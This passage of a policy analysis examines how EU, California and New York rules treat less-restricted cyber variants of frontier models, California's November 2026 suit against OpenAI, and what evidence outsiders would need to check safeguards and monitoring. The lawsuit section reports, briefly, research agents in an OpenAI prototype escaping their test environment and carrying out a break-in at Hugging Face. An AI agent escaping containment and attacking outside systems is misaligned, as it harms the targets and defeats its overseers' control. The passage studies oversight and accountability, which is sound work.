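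Regulators can reasonably use computing power to find new models that might be highly capable, because training such models takes a lot of it. This method works poorly for finding models that no longer refuse harmful requests. Regulators could lower the computing limit, but a limit low enough to cover the example would also cover many harmless modifications, such as training a model to write in a company's style.

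### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has a rule that fits variants better. A developer of a frontier model, defined as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. If the developer's annual revenue exceeds $500 million, the report must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and outside evaluators' role in them. Making a model available only to selected customers still counts as release, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model.

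The law does not define "substantially modified". A model whose completion rate for advanced cyber requests rises from 2.0% to 95.0% would seem to qualify on any ordinary reading, however little computing the change took. OpenAI may still have complied with the law when it delayed GPT-5.6-Cyber's system card, because developers don't have to put the required information in a system card, and the launch post did contain a risk rating, some test results and a description of the controls. The law requires only summaries, so a developer could comply without giving outsiders enough evidence to check its conclusion.

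The definition of catastrophic risk is also narrow. It covers incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. For cyberattacks, it covers a model that acts without meaningful human oversight. If a criminal directed GPT-5.6-Cyber through each stage of an attack, the attack might fall outside the definition, even though vetting is supposed to prevent this kind of misuse.

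New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. After amendments, its disclosure duties closely resemble those in California's SB 53. It gives large developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in most cases under SB 53. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee these developers.

The table shows how the main rules would probably treat three ways of making a permissive model from a frontier model they already cover.

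| Change | EU rules | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| The original developer retrains it to refuse less | No new model, but a new assessment before release if the change undermines the old one | New report if the change is substantial |
| The original developer only removes outside filters for some customers | The same, since the Code counts changes in safeguards | Unclear, because the model itself has not changed |
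| Another company retrains an open-weight model using little computing | Normally no developer's duties | Normally no duties, because the company did not use enough computing to be a frontier developer |

The rules therefore work best when OpenAI or Anthropic makes the variant. They largely do not cover variants made by outside developers, who are also the least likely to vet their users.

None of these laws sets a numerical limit on acceptable risk. In California, however, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million per violation for failing to follow its own published framework. If that framework requires sufficient safeguards before release, the state could in principle ask a court whether the developer had good grounds for saying its safeguards were sufficient.

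### California's suit against OpenAI

A court may soon have to assess OpenAI's safeguards. On November 16, 2026, California sued the company over the Hugging Face break-in, alleging that it was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times, 2026).

OpenAI has called the break-in a "warning shot". It says the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack. This claim helps OpenAI defend those products, but the state could also use it to argue that OpenAI had effective protections available and did not apply them to the research prototype mainly responsible for the attack. OpenAI could reply that a test environment needs different protections, and that nobody had good reason to expect the agents to escape as they did.

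The case would be an imperfect precedent for cyber variants. It concerns what a model did inside a developer's own tests, and no customer had asked for the attack. OpenAI said in August that GPT-5.6-Cyber was not involved. A ruling on whether OpenAI failed to contain a prototype would not establish whether its checks on Daybreak customers were adequate.

The suit could still make safeguards easier to judge. A court can order a company to produce internal documents and question staff under oath, which no evaluator can do. It might learn what OpenAI's employees knew about the risk, what protections they considered and why they rejected some. If the two sides settle, much of this may never become public.

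Courts also usually act only after somebody has suffered harm. A judge who knows that an attack succeeded may find it hard to assess fairly what the developer should have expected. Outsiders need evidence earlier if they are to check a developer's judgement before any harm occurs.

### What an outsider would need

An outsider can confirm or reject a developer's judgement that its safeguards suffice only if they can compare the developer's evidence with a standard the developer set before it saw the results. The table applies this to GPT-5.6-Cyber.

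| OpenAI's claim or assumption | Evidence an outsider would need | In the August launch post |
|---|---|---|
| The variant is below Critical | Results of long trials on hardened targets | The conclusion only |
| Approved users rarely misuse it | Rejected applications, banned accounts and an independent review of accounts | A list of the checks |
| Monitoring catches those who do | Detection rate and delay when testers with approved accounts attempt misuse | Mention of monitoring, with no results |
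| The model stays within its authorised targets | Violation rate, number of runs and a description of the tasks | No rate (OpenAI published one in November) |
| The remaining risk is low enough | The level of risk that OpenAI had decided to accept | Nothing |

OpenAI could publish most of this without helping attackers. A detection rate reveals less than a description of what the monitors detect, and a count of banned accounts doesn't identify anyone. OpenAI could show the more sensitive evidence to an evaluator, who would report whether the safeguards met the standard.

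An evaluator may have to review many accounts to find rare misuse. Suppose five of Daybreak's 2,000 approved organisations are misusing their access. An evaluator who examines 100 at random has only about a 23% chance of including one of the five, and might not recognise the misuse on seeing it. For a 95% chance, the evaluator would have to examine about 900. It would be more efficient to start with the accounts that have the most permissive access or the most unusual activity, and add a random sample in case the monitors are missing something.

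The evaluator would also need to test the exact version and access tier that customers use, and repeat the tests when either changes. Customers and regulators would have learned fairly little about the June version of GPT-5.5-Cyber from a favourable report on the May preview, even though both had the same name.
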